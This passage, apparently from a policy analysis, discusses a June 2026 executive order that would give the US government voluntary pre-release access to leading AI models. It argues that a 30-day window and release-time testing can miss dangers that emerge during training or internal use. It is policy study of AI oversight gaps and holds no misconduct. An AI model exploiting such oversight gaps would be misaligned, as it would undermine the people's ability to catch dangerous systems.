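A June 2026 executive order calls for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Officials could then discover a dangerous model while its developer can still withhold it. Thirty days is a quarter of the response time in the example, so the access would help mainly if officials could persuade the developer to delay the release.

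Testing models only at release would be too late to catch a danger that appears during training or while a company uses a model internally. Companies already use unreleased models to speed up their own research, so officials might not see an AI until after it had contributed to the next step. If two steps happened between releases, officials would see them as one.
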